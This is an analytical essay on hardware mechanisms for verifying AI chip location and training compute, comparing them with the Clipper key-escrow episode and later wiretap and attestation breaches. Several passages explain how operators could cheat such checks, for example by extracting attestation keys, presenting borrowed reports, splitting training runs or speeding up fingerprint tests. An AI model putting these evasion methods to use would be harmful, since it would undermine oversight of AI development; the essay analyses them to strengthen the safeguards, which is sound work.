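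2. A second chip in the enclosure, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read everything that goes in or out, along with part of the AI chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign data.
3. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run above a certain size. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or a quorum of states could set them together, in which case the processor would reject any update that too few states had signed.
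4. The guarantee processor condenses its detailed records into a short signed claim, which can be as simple as a yes or no.

No flexHEG secure enough for international use exists yet. When *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) first set out the design at length, a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 per unit. The proof of concept was a starting point for other researchers and did not meet all the security requirements.

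### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose that a law limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and that a company trains a model for ten days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 864,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

The company is well under the limit, but it doesn't want to reveal the exact figure, which could help competitors work out its methods. With flexHEGs, it could prove its compliance as follows:

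1. Training starts from random weights. Whenever a chip produces an intermediate result, such as an updated piece of the weights, its guarantee processor counts the operations involved and signs a receipt.
2. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip. That chip's guarantee processor checks the signature and adds its own count, keeping track of where the earlier operations took place so that it doesn't count any of them twice.
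3. When training ends, the guarantee processors trace the receipts back to the random starting point and add them up.
4. One of them compares the total with the limit and signs a statement that the model with a particular fingerprint used fewer than 10^25 operations.
5. The regulator checks the signature.

The regulator learns that the answer is yes, while the exact total, the code, the training data and the weights stay in the data centre. This is privacy-preserving verification, in which the verifier learns whether a claim is true and as little else as possible. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, proposes the same approach for safety tests. The hardware would confirm that a model had passed and reveal nothing more.

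But the statement covers only one model. Running at full speed for 30 days, the same chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which would leave enough capacity after the declared run for a secret run more than twice the limit. The company would have to combine receipts for everything its chips did that month, including idle time, to show that none of the work belonged to a larger run. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting.

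### What the verifier must still trust

Cryptography protects the receipts from alteration after the guarantee processor signs them. The regulator would still have to trust several other things:

- **The enclosure.** Anyone who extracted the private key could sign false receipts.
- **The factory.** Someone could alter the guarantee processor before it went into the enclosure.
- **The firmware.** An honest chip with a faulty counting program would sign the wrong answer.
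- **The list of chips.** The company might own others that have no guarantee processor.
- **The boundaries of the run.** A developer could do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data, or train several smaller networks that later operate as one system.
- **The limit.** The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors deal with the factory problem partly by testing a random sample of about one in 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is:

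1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The chance that sampling detects tampering falls to about 10% for 100 altered devices and 0.1% for a single device. A secret training run would need many compromised chips, but one might be enough to smuggle out a finished model, so sampling is much better at protecting a limit on training than at preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie would add other checks, such as cameras in the factory and random allocation of devices to customers, so that a saboteur could not simply buy the altered batch.

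Publishing the design would help outsiders find mistakes, but it wouldn't remove all suspicion. The random-number generator that the NSA reportedly weakened was part of a published standard. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states jointly examine the reason for every design choice. If the states couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors produced different outputs. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protected the comparison.

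### Safeguards and the Clipper choices they would reverse

Each safeguard below would reverse a choice the US government made with Clipper. An earlier study, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), proposed the outside attack tests and also recommended introducing the mechanisms in stages. The proposals for an expiry date and redress are the least developed.

| Safeguard | Clipper choice it would reverse | Nearest proposal for AI chips |
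|---|---|---|
| Published design | The NSA classified the Skipjack cipher | Petrie and colleagues would publish all hardware and software designs for the mechanism |
| Outside attack tests before a mandate | Cleared experts had little time for their review, and Blaze demonstrated the forgery after NIST had issued the standard | CNAS recommends official attack teams and public rewards for finding flaws |
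| Narrow purpose in law | The White House and NIST created the scheme by directive and standard | O'Gara and colleagues want legal limits on what officials may see and do |
| Data kept by the operator | Two agencies held the components of every unit key | Petrie and colleagues would let nothing leave without the owner's permission and review |
| Several parties needed for changes | Both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch | A quorum would sign rule changes, and CNAS suggests that governments and companies jointly issue licences |
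| Expiry date | A unit key worked for the life of the telephone | O'Gara and colleagues propose a review at least once a year |
| Redress for errors | Once police had a key, only procedure kept them from hearing calls outside the warrant | O'Gara and colleagues list judicial review |

A published design and outside tests might have exposed Clipper's forgery problem before the government adopted the standard. But fixing it would only have made escrow harder to evade, and the database of keys would have remained. Leaving the keys with users would have removed the database, but it would also have defeated the purpose of key escrow, which was to let the state decrypt calls without the user's cooperation.

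A regulator checking a chip's location or total training compute needs only the answer, so the operator can keep everything else private. This is a good reason to think better design could save chip verification, even though it could not have saved Clipper.

Location checks could reveal less than they do now. A chip in Singapore that could reply to a nearby landmark in 1 ms could instead wait 10 ms before replying. The regulator would then know only that the chip was within 1,000 km of the landmark, which is enough to rule out mainland China. Petrie and colleagues also describe a version in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

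If a quorum of any three out of five states could change the rules, those three could impose a rule on the other two. Requiring four signatures makes that harder, but it also lets any two states block every update. Under one version of flexHEG, a chip would stop working unless it installed an update about every three months, so a deadlock could shut down data centres in countries that were not involved in the dispute. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues suggested letting chips return permanently to a basic set of rules, perhaps only a limit on how many chips could work together.

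The CNAS proposal for licences raises a similar problem. A chip would use up its licence as it worked and then slow down or stop. CNAS says this does not imply a power to turn chips off at will, and the owner would know how much work the licence still allowed. But an authority could stop the chip by refusing to renew the licence, and if each licence covered little work, this would differ little from a kill switch.

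### New rules for old chips

People who fear government control object that flexible hardware can receive new rules after millions of people depend on it. A later update might make chips report their users or refuse certain work, without anyone replacing the hardware. Nvidia's objection to kill switches is strongest here, because the guarantee processor would already have the access such an update would need.

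The designers originally hoped to prevent this. The *flexHEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, promised a system without chip registries, geolocation or inspections. The rules on each chip would limit what later rules could do, so no government could start requiring the chips to send back information.

By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought that such a limit was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Programmers would have to define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them in any future update, and put those definitions in permanent firmware that nobody could correct later. Even if this worked, the people who control the rules might not agree to restrict themselves.

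Petrie and colleagues also concluded that early flexHEGs would need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify trusting an untried enclosure completely. Inspectors have to know where the chips are and who owns them, which requires a registry. Engineering limits rather than political pressure had thus eliminated two of the design's original privacy promises before anyone deployed it, and its own designers published the change. But a legislator who relied on the 2024 description would have promised the public something the engineers no longer expected to deliver.

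Their preferred solution is a chip that only verifies claims and never forces its owner to install an update. This would protect owners from new rules, but some would keep running firmware with known flaws. CNAS instead proposed a security module that would block any chip whose firmware was out of date. It added that the features "need not be used immediately" once governments had mandated them. CNAS sees this as an advantage because officials could respond quickly to a new threat. But it is hard to reconcile with limiting the features to a narrow purpose by law, because they would be in place before anyone had decided what they were for.

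In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues reply that a determined government could achieve similar surveillance with cruder methods. It could allow only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and order them to monitor their customers. That is true, but an automatic system would make the same surveillance cheaper. One way to reduce the risk is to build less flexible hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* says that narrowly tailored mechanisms might be both easier to build and more desirable. For example, a chip that can only prove its location would do little to help an official find out what its owner was computing.

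### Too little information to catch cheating

Supporters of strict enforcement worry instead that a yes-or-no claim gives an investigator almost nothing to follow up, and that a false yes looks the same as a true one. With detailed records, an inspector might notice an odd pattern that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

Some questions also have no technical answer. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI to search for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation may be identical whether the company plans to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. No one can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a guarantee processor to certify one, either. In such cases the verifier might have to read the detailed receipts, perhaps in a controlled room from which it could take away only what it remembered. The operator would then have to reveal much more than a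 yes-or-no answer.

Requiring operators' consent to share data creates a further difficulty, because dishonest operators will refuse. A law could treat refusal as a failed check, as the Chip Security Act would do for some chips that do not respond, but sharing would then not really be voluntary. Operators could still see each message before it left and confirm that it contained nothing extra.

Developers might also split a large training run among clusters that each appeared to be under the limit. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could connect the clusters, so developers would not have to break into every chip. Detecting this would require comparing records from several data centres, which is the kind of central collection the privacy rules are meant to avoid.

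Tighter security can harm honest owners too. If each chip's enclosure raised a false alarm once every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three false alarms a day, and each could erase a key or disable an expensive chip. A right to judicial review is little help during a training run, so owners would need a quick way to get a replacement key, with checks strict enough to stop a smuggler from using the same procedure.

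### Safeguards in the bills and laws

The Chip Security Act contains partial versions of three of the safeguards. A protective clause on kill switches narrows the Act's purpose. The House committee's version requires an assessment before any requirement for enhanced mechanisms. This provides a chance to test the mechanisms, but it is not the same as inviting outsiders to attack a working chip. Companies also get time to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure, which should prevent some mistaken reports but is not a right of appeal.

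The committee's version goes against the data safeguard by allowing the Commerce Department to keep a central record of chips and their users. The deadlines, the reporting rule and the protective clause do not require a published design, a second party's approval for changes, or an expiry date. The department could add some of these requirements when writing the detailed rules, but a later administration could remove them more easily than if they were in the Act.

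The omissions matter less for a simple location check than for the operating licences that Representative Foster hopes to propose in 2027. A flawed licensing system could stop a data centre from operating, whereas a flawed location check might lead to a wasted inspection. Any licensing bill should therefore require shared control and a fast remedy for errors.

Registration laws in California and New York rely on confidentiality more than on limits to what officials may collect, and even confidential reports can pass between government bodies. California's yearly advice on its definitions resembles the annual review that O'Gara and colleagues recommend. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law. A signed compute claim could eventually let either state confirm that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations without asking for more documents.

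For output tracing, the most useful safeguard is to leave out information about the user. The EU's marking duty does this. California's does so only partly, because it requires a unique identifier but not a log linking that identifier to an account. China's rule requires certain user records to be kept for at least six months but doesn't require anyone to delete them afterward.

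## Does a mandated mechanism make systems less secure?

A required mechanism can fail in several ways that people tend to lump together. The device's owner may cheat by making the check give a false answer, as the flaw Matt Blaze found in Clipper allowed. The check may also leak data, or let an outsider disable or control the device. Cheating mainly harms whoever relies on the answer, which for a mandate is usually the government, while leaks and outside control harm the owner.

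### Forging Clipper's access field

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received an access field that passed its check. To test how strict this check was, Blaze used a Tessera card, an encryption card for computers that the NSA had supplied. The card's chip had the same escrow functions as Clipper.

The receiving chip could verify very little of the field. The 32-bit serial number belonged to the other chip, and the 80-bit session key was encrypted with the other chip's unit key, which the receiving chip did not have. That left the 16-bit checksum, which depended on the session key and on a starting value that changed with each session:

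2^16 = 65,536 possible checksums

Someone testing fields of random bits on their own chip would therefore need about 65,536 attempts, on average, to find one that it accepted. The other party's chip would accept it too, and both sides would get Skipjack's full protection. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and could not recover the session key.

The flaw defeated the government's access without exposing anyone's messages. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of 2 June 1994 pointed out that an eavesdropper without the escrowed keys was no better off than before. It also quoted Blaze's draft, which said that a 28-minute delay was too long for setting up a telephone call. The delay would matter less for email, which the Tessera card was meant to protect. NIST added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely buy a device without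 escrow, or encrypt their calls a second time with another device. This was probably true, but it weakened the case for a system intended to preserve wiretaps.

A 32-bit checksum would have solved the problem by lengthening a 28-minute search to about three and a half years. But the three parts already filled the 128-bit field, so the designers would have had to enlarge the field, and the longer checksum would not have made users' calls any safer.

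### Stored keys and forward secrecy

The argument that escrow endangers users comes mainly from two reports by cryptographers and security researchers. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argued that any design meeting governments' requirements would be dangerous. Governments wanted police to be able to get keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user finding out. Any system that could do this needed an extremely sensitive secret key, or a collection of them, that was always available. Splitting the keys between agencies or leaving them with private companies would not remove that requirement. The group thought a worldwide system might cost many billions of dollars. The second edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), called the main finding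 "substantively unchallenged".

In their 1997 report, Abelson and colleagues also distinguished encryption keys from signing keys. A company might want a spare key to its stored files, but nobody needs to recover a lost signing key, they wrote, because the owner can cancel it and get a new one. Keeping copies of signing keys would do harm, since anyone with a copy could sign in the owner's name. The same holds for the attestation keys in AI chips, although replacing one is harder when the manufacturer has fused it into the chip.

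Most of the same people worked on a second study after the FBI's director and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted messages. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that exceptional access would do more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because so much more now depended on encryption. Its first objection was that exceptional access would undo forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each decryption key immediately after use.

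Suppose a messaging service handles 10,000 conversations a day and uses one long-term key to protect all their session keys. A spy who records the encrypted traffic for three years and then steals the long-term key can read about 11 million conversations. With forward secrecy, the two sides create a temporary key for each conversation and then delete it. The long-term key only proves the server's identity, so stealing it does not unlock the recordings. Exceptional access would require someone to keep the temporary keys, or another key that could recover them, and a spy could steal whatever was kept.

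Attestation doesn't have this problem. A thief with a chip's signing key could forge its next location report but could not decrypt the chip's earlier data. One mechanism that O'Gara and colleagues discuss is closer to escrow. It would limit how many chips can work together by having them encrypt the data they send one another, so whoever controlled the decryption keys would determine which chips could connect. The encryption would also make it harder to steal a model during training. But if a regulator issued the keys and kept copies, it could decrypt intercepted training traffic. It would be safer for the regulator to sign a list of permitted chips and let the chips agree on keys among themselves.

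The second objection in the 2015 report was complexity. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in unforeseen ways, and Abelson and colleagues expected hundreds of thousands of developers to have to build and test access features. Police normally use such features without the suspect's knowledge, and this secrecy would make testing harder. Chip verification is easier to build and test because a few companies design most AI chips and an owner can know exactly when a location check takes place.

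The third objection was that a store of access keys would be a concentrated target. Security engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or dividing them among several people, but these methods are too slow for police who want quick access. The report's example was a Google database of surveillance targets. Chinese agents broke into it, presumably to learn which of their own people the United States was watching.

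### Damage from wiretap and export rules

Clipper had too few users for anyone to measure how much harm escrow would have done. But governments did impose wiretap requirements and limits on exported encryption, which caused measurable damage.

From about August 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in 2007. Ericsson had built a wiretap function into the network's switches, as laws in many countries required. The intruders installed their own software and used that function to copy calls to other phones. Vodafone had not bought the companion software for ordering and recording wiretaps, so its staff had no routine way to notice unauthorised ones. They discovered the intrusion only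 after some text messages failed to arrive.

Vodafone Greece was not using the function that the intruders took over. This is a problem for the CNAS proposal to mandate chip features before governments need them. Intruders can take over a dormant feature just as they can an active one, and its owner has less reason to monitor it. A dormant location check would be much less useful to intruders than a dormant wiretap, but a dormant licensing function could let them shut down a data centre.

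The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in October 2024, affected far more companies. Hackers working for the Chinese government broke into American telephone networks and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court orders. By the end of December the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

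The wiretap mandate was responsible for only part of that harm. The hackers often got in through known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and telephone companies would keep call records for billing even if no police force asked for them. The mandate added a system that held information about people under investigation. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find out which of its agents the FBI had identified.

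Export rules weakened security in a different way. In the 1990s American companies could export web software only with weak ciphers, generally limited to 40-bit keys for the data and 512-bit public keys. (Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every value.) Many web servers supported these "export-grade" ciphers so that foreign customers could connect. The United States dropped the limits in January 2000, but the software continued to include the ciphers.

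In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which let anyone who could intercept a connection force both sides to use an export-grade key. More than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted such keys, and breaking one cost about $100 in rented computing. In May another group announced a related flaw, Logjam, which initially affected 8.4% of encrypted sites among the million most popular domains. These flaws exposed people using modern browsers 15 years after the policy had ended.

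A location check leaves a chip's encryption at full strength, so the AI proposals would not repeat this mistake directly. But the export ciphers show that a law's expiry does not remove a function from equipment already in use. A chip mandate that ended after five years would also need to give owners a way to delete the function, and someone would have to confirm that it worked.

### Stolen attestation keys

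Most attestation for AI chips today is part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data in memory so that the company running the machine can't read it. The processor signs a report that the protections are on. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on the latest Intel and AMD processors (The Hacker News, 2025).

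*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that a hobbyist could assemble from secondhand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The researchers used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust status. They could then sign false reports that appeared to come from protected machines. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own work ran without protection.

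They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, so their result has limited implications for smuggling. In a location check, each GPU has to respond with its own key, so a smuggler who wanted 100 GPUs in Shenzhen to appear to be in Singapore would still need 100 GPU keys. The borrowed report is a bigger problem for claims about what a machine is running, because a company could show an inspector a valid report from a compliant machine and do the prohibited work on another.

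Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protections, so export officials can't rely on those protections when the suspect owns the building. Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Several services that relied on attestation responded by checking where their machines were, to exclude any outside a secure data centre. This remedy could become circular if combined with chip tracking. A regulator might trust a chip's signature because the chip is in a reputable data centre, when the only evidence of the chip's location is that signature. An inspector's visit or a separate record from the data centre would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the signature.

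Some attacks don't require physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors. AMD derives attestation keys from that secret, so a thief could sign false attestations that the processor is running newer, corrected firmware. Verifiers normally deal with a known flaw by rejecting machines that haven't installed the update, but a stolen root secret makes that check unreliable.

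Designers of model attestation often assume that such attacks won't happen. *PAL*M*, a January 2026 design for proving facts about large generative models, treats both Intel's protections and Nvidia's H100 hardware as trustworthy. This is normal in computer security research, since every design has to start from some assumptions. But the paper appeared three months after the public demonstration against the same Intel technology. A law that relied on such a design would need to specify who may have physical possession of the machine.

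The attacks also exposed private data, including the master key of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. That data leaked through a weakness in the processors' memory protection, which manufacturers sold for reasons unrelated to a mandate. A mandate that used the same processors would have this existing weakness, whereas a wiretap mandate creates a new way to access the data. The research is therefore strong evidence that owners can cheat attestation, but almost no evidence that a signed location report would expose an owner's work.

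### Fingerprints instead of keys

If an owner can extract a key from a chip, one response is to identify the chip by something nobody can extract. Tee and Happel propose using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes the parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they update it varies from chip to chip and forms a fingerprint.

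A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the program also takes a random number, called a seed, that changes the race. Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A verifier would later send one of those seeds, compare the returned fingerprint with the record, and time the reply.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs with two seeds and ten runs each, 480 runs in total. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. At the low end of that interval, each round of checks on a million GPUs would misidentify 15,000. The real error rate could be higher, because a program is more likely to confuse two GPUs among a million than among 24.

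Speed is a more serious difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, or 2,900 ms, and the verifier has to separate that time from the signal's journey. Moving a GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen adds at least 26 ms to the round trip:

26 ÷ 2,900 ≈ 0.9%

An operator who made the program run 1% faster could therefore hide the move. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and mention that an adversary might run the chip above its normal speed. They would need a much faster test, or one whose running time hardly varies and that nobody can speed up.

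Fingerprints would also require a database of secrets, as key escrow did, because the verifier has to store the correct answers. Anyone who stole those answers could respond for any GPU in the database without having it. The theft would be less harmful than that of an escrow database, because the thief could not read anyone's data, but it would make the location check useless for every chip in the database.

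The stored answers are limited too, because the verifier should use each seed only once. Weekly checks for five years would take 260 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, fingerprinting each GPU would take the manufacturer about an hour and 40 minutes. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same after shipping, ageing or temperature changes, or whether an adversary could simulate a GPU well enough to imitate it. They suggest keeping several different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so an adversary who has defeated the known ones might still fail the next challenge.

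### Nikon's false signature

A check can also fail when nobody has stolen a key. On 27 August 2025 the camera maker Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera attach signed provenance metadata to photographs. Nikon (2025) described the function as a beta version and said the service "increases the credibility of images". About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that someone could make the camera sign a picture it should have rejected.

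The photographer who discovered the flaw, Adam Horshack, later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The cryptography worked and the signature was genuine, but the camera had accepted false input before signing.

Nikon suspended the service and cancelled every certificate it had issued. This had two side effects:

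- Honest photographers lost the proof attached to their real pictures, because a cancelled certificate no longer counts for any image.
- Horshack's forgery still passed many online checks. The standard checking tools could look up cancelled certificates but did not do so by default, and Nikon had no control over them.

Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's service could also keep signing new pictures. The tools rejected the forgery when Horshack made them check for revoked certificates, but most people were not using that check. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled almost a year later.

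Nikon's scheme was voluntary and was meant to prove that pictures were real, whereas labelling laws require marks on synthetic ones. The same weakness in a labelling scheme could let someone obtain a valid "made by AI" signature for a real photograph and use it to discredit the picture. Watermarks have a similar risk if the detector uses a secret key, because anyone with the key could also produce watermarked text. A company that has to offer a public detector should therefore run it on its own servers and keep the key there.

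Chip makers would face Nikon's problem on a larger scale. If attackers extracted keys from one model of GPU, the manufacturer might have to cancel the keys of every GPU of that model, and honest owners would then fail location checks along with smugglers. A mandate needs a procedure for this before it takes effect, including a way for honest owners to prove their chips' location until they get new keys.

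### Government files and user records

An authority that registers models has to keep the files somewhere, and they could be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Abelson and colleagues used the case to show how much harm results when many organisations depend on one institution with poor security.

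An AI register would contain far fewer names, and some of its entries, such as the addresses and contacts in New York's disclosure statement, would be of little use to a thief. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from them which safeguards had failed. The reporting deadlines are short, so a report may reach officials before the developer has fixed the problem.

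Each office that receives a copy is another place to steal it from. Suppose that every office has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. The chance that at least one copy leaks is:

- one office: 1%
- ten offices: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%
- fifty offices: 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The 1% is only an illustration, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about proposals to share reports among all the states. A state could instead share a short warning and leave the full report with the office that first received it. The EU's practice of asking for technical documents when it needs them is also safer than collecting them all in advance.

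Output tracing creates a larger store of private data if companies record which account produced what. An intruder who copied those records could learn what individual people had asked an AI to write or draw. Salt Typhoon is the closest precedent, since call records and wiretap requests are also data about individuals that companies keep or prepare for the state. Deleting the records early is the best protection because intruders can't steal deleted data, which is much the same reason that forward secrecy works.

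### Control from outside

There is less evidence about outsiders disabling AI chips, because no government has required a mechanism that would let them, although proposals exist. The 2024 IAPS paper on location verification describes "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if nobody could verify its location, and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in certain regions. Mobile networks already block phones reported stolen in a similar way. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips in countries under export controls as a possible benefit of reliable location checks.

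Region locking would make ordinary failures more damaging. A landmark that fails for a day would otherwise produce a list of chips to recheck, but under region locking it could stop a cluster of 10,000 chips and waste 240,000 chip-hours. An attacker could cause the same outage on purpose by blocking the connection. A long grace period would reduce the damage but also give smugglers more time.

A check that only signs replies could not do this. An intruder might still exploit a bug in the software that receives the challenges to get further into the machine, as with any networked software. AI chips already accept firmware signed by their manufacturer, so even without a mandate, someone who stole Nvidia's firmware signing key could probably alter or disable its GPUs. Unlike a location mandate, a licensing mandate would create a second power of this kind and give it to a government office or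 its contractor.

The Decoder also mentions that the Chinese cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about backdoors. Those questions are evidence of distrust, not of a weakness. If Nvidia published the location software and a way to confirm that a chip was running the same version, outsiders could settle part of the dispute by inspecting it.

### Tests that could settle the rest

Fairly ordinary experiments would resolve several of these uncertainties. The testers should not work for the manufacturer or for the agency that wants the mandate. They should publish their results before the mandate takes effect, but could withhold the details of an attack until the manufacturer has fixed the vulnerability.

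| Mechanism | What the evidence already shows | What remains uncertain | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by key | Cheating, on server processors | The cost of extracting a GPU's own key and keeping the GPU usable | Give outside teams current GPUs for six months and record the cost per chip |
| Attestation by fingerprint | Good accuracy on 24 GPUs, with no attack tests | Stability, imitation and speed | Test thousands of GPUs before and after shipping, and pay attackers to imitate them |
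| Registration databases | Leaks, from other government databases | How well AI offices protect their files | Plant false reports and have testers try to steal them from every office with a copy |
| Output tracing | Cheating, in Nikon's camera; leaks, in similar telephone records | Whether people can forge AI marks, and whether account records are safe | Hold a public forgery contest, and attack a copy of the records system filled with invented users |
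| Remote licensing | No record, because nobody has deployed it on AI chips | Whether an intruder could stop many chips at once | Give testers a stolen employee's login and an isolated cluster to shut down |

For attestation, the cost of repeating an extraction on many chips matters more than the cost of the first one. Equipment that costs $1,000 and works on 1,000 GPUs adds only $1 to the cost of each, so most of the expense would be skilled labour. A laboratory could use a method that destroyed half the GPUs, but a smuggler, who needs working GPUs to sell, couldn't afford the losses. If extraction cost more per chip than the smuggler's profit, location checks could be useful even after researchers had broken them.

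Licensing should have to meet a stricter standard, because one successful attack could stop thousands of chips that belong to honest owners. A reasonable rule would forbid any function that can disable a chip until testers with inside access have tried and failed to misuse it. This test would fit naturally into the Chip Security Act's assessment of enhanced mechanisms.

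## Would buyers and manufacturers accept it?

Very few customers bought Clipper, but that may not be what ended key escrow. Jarvis and Martin concluded in a 2024 study that American companies' fear of losing foreign sales was decisive, and that technical flaws, lawsuits and the deadlock in Congress mattered much less. Nvidia and its trade association now make a similar argument about foreign customers, so the quality of the original evidence matters.

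### What officials and campaigners remembered

Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people for interviews between October 2020 and March 2021. About 30% replied and just over 20% agreed to take part. The study lists 11 participants:

- **Government:** Stewart Baker and Richard George of the NSA, Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's interagency committee on encryption, and William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department
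- **Industry:** Jim Bidzos of RSA and Douglas Miller of the Software Publishers Association
- **Digital rights groups:** Jim Dempsey, Mitch Kapor, Marc Rotenberg and Bruce Schneier
- **Academia:** Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI

Participants gave what they thought was the main reason before they heard specific questions about industry, cryptographers and lawsuits, which reduced the risk of leading them towards an answer. But they were recalling events from more than 23 years earlier, and many had a reputation to defend. Secrecy laws may also have limited what the former officials could say. The participants included no FBI official, nobody from Microsoft, which dominated the lobbying, and no foreign official or customer.

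McConnell, who helped run the policy, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" in ending it. Denning also thought industry played perhaps the largest role. Reinsch doubted that there was a single cause, but said everyone understood that escrow would fail if companies didn't want it to work. Baker thought the companies and the privacy groups had won together, and was not sure the privacy groups could have won alone.

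George disagreed. "I didn't see industry as being a big influencer," he told Jarvis and Martin. He considered the court rulings the "main driver" and thought the administration gave up because so much of the country was angry about privacy. Jarvis and Martin question whether he could see the lobbying from his post, which dealt with protecting American systems. Their doubt is fair, but other participants also saw only part of what happened. For example, Bidzos, who organised much of the lobbying, thinks it made the difference.

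George was the only participant to dismiss industry's influence, but Rotenberg also thought the court decisions mattered. McConnell's evidence against this is that the briefing papers for senior officials and the president never mentioned the lawsuits. However, the Justice Department reviewed those papers, and Jarvis and Martin suggest the department may have preferred not to draw attention to cases that threatened the policy.

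None of the participants named Blaze's forgery of the access field as the decisive reason. But Dempsey said the 1997 report by Abelson and colleagues stopped the government from claiming it knew what it was doing. The technical and commercial objections are hard to separate, because a foreign bank that thought escrow was unsafe would have had good reason not to buy products that used it.

The interviews are decent evidence that officials believed the companies, but much weaker evidence that the companies were right. Dempsey said the argument about foreign sales became "almost an immovable object" in Washington, whether or not it was true.

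### Sales, promises and refusals in the 1990s

AT&T's Clipper device cost over $1,000 and encrypted calls only to another compatible device, so two people had to spend over $2,000 before either benefited. The FBI bought about 9,000 devices to get the market started. AT&T had sold at most 15,000 secure telephones of all kinds by early 1996. If the FBI's order was part of that total, everyone else had bought no more than about 6,000, and some of those had no Clipper chip.

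These sales figures are terrible, but they do not isolate the effect of escrow, because a version without it might also have sold badly at that price. AT&T had planned to sell such a version, the original DES model, but Blaze recalls that the company withdrew it and that it quickly disappeared from the market. Customers therefore had little chance to compare the device with and without a spare key for the government.

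The Software Publishers Association provided more direct evidence of competition in June 1993, when it counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American companies could not freely export, and 15 were mass-market programs. The association had a stake in the result because it wanted looser export rules. Its count doesn't measure sales, but it does show that customers who disliked American products had foreign alternatives.

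A 1998 report by an advisory committee to the president found that business customers treated encryption as a "checklist item" and would refuse software without it. German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had gained business because of American policy. But the committee was studying export controls, which mostly forced American companies to sell weak encryption abroad. A customer who refused a 40-bit product might have accepted a much stronger one with escrowed keys.

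In October 1996 the administration tried to win the companies' cooperation by letting them export 56-bit encryption in return for a promise of key recovery. Companies could start exporting immediately and provide key recovery later.

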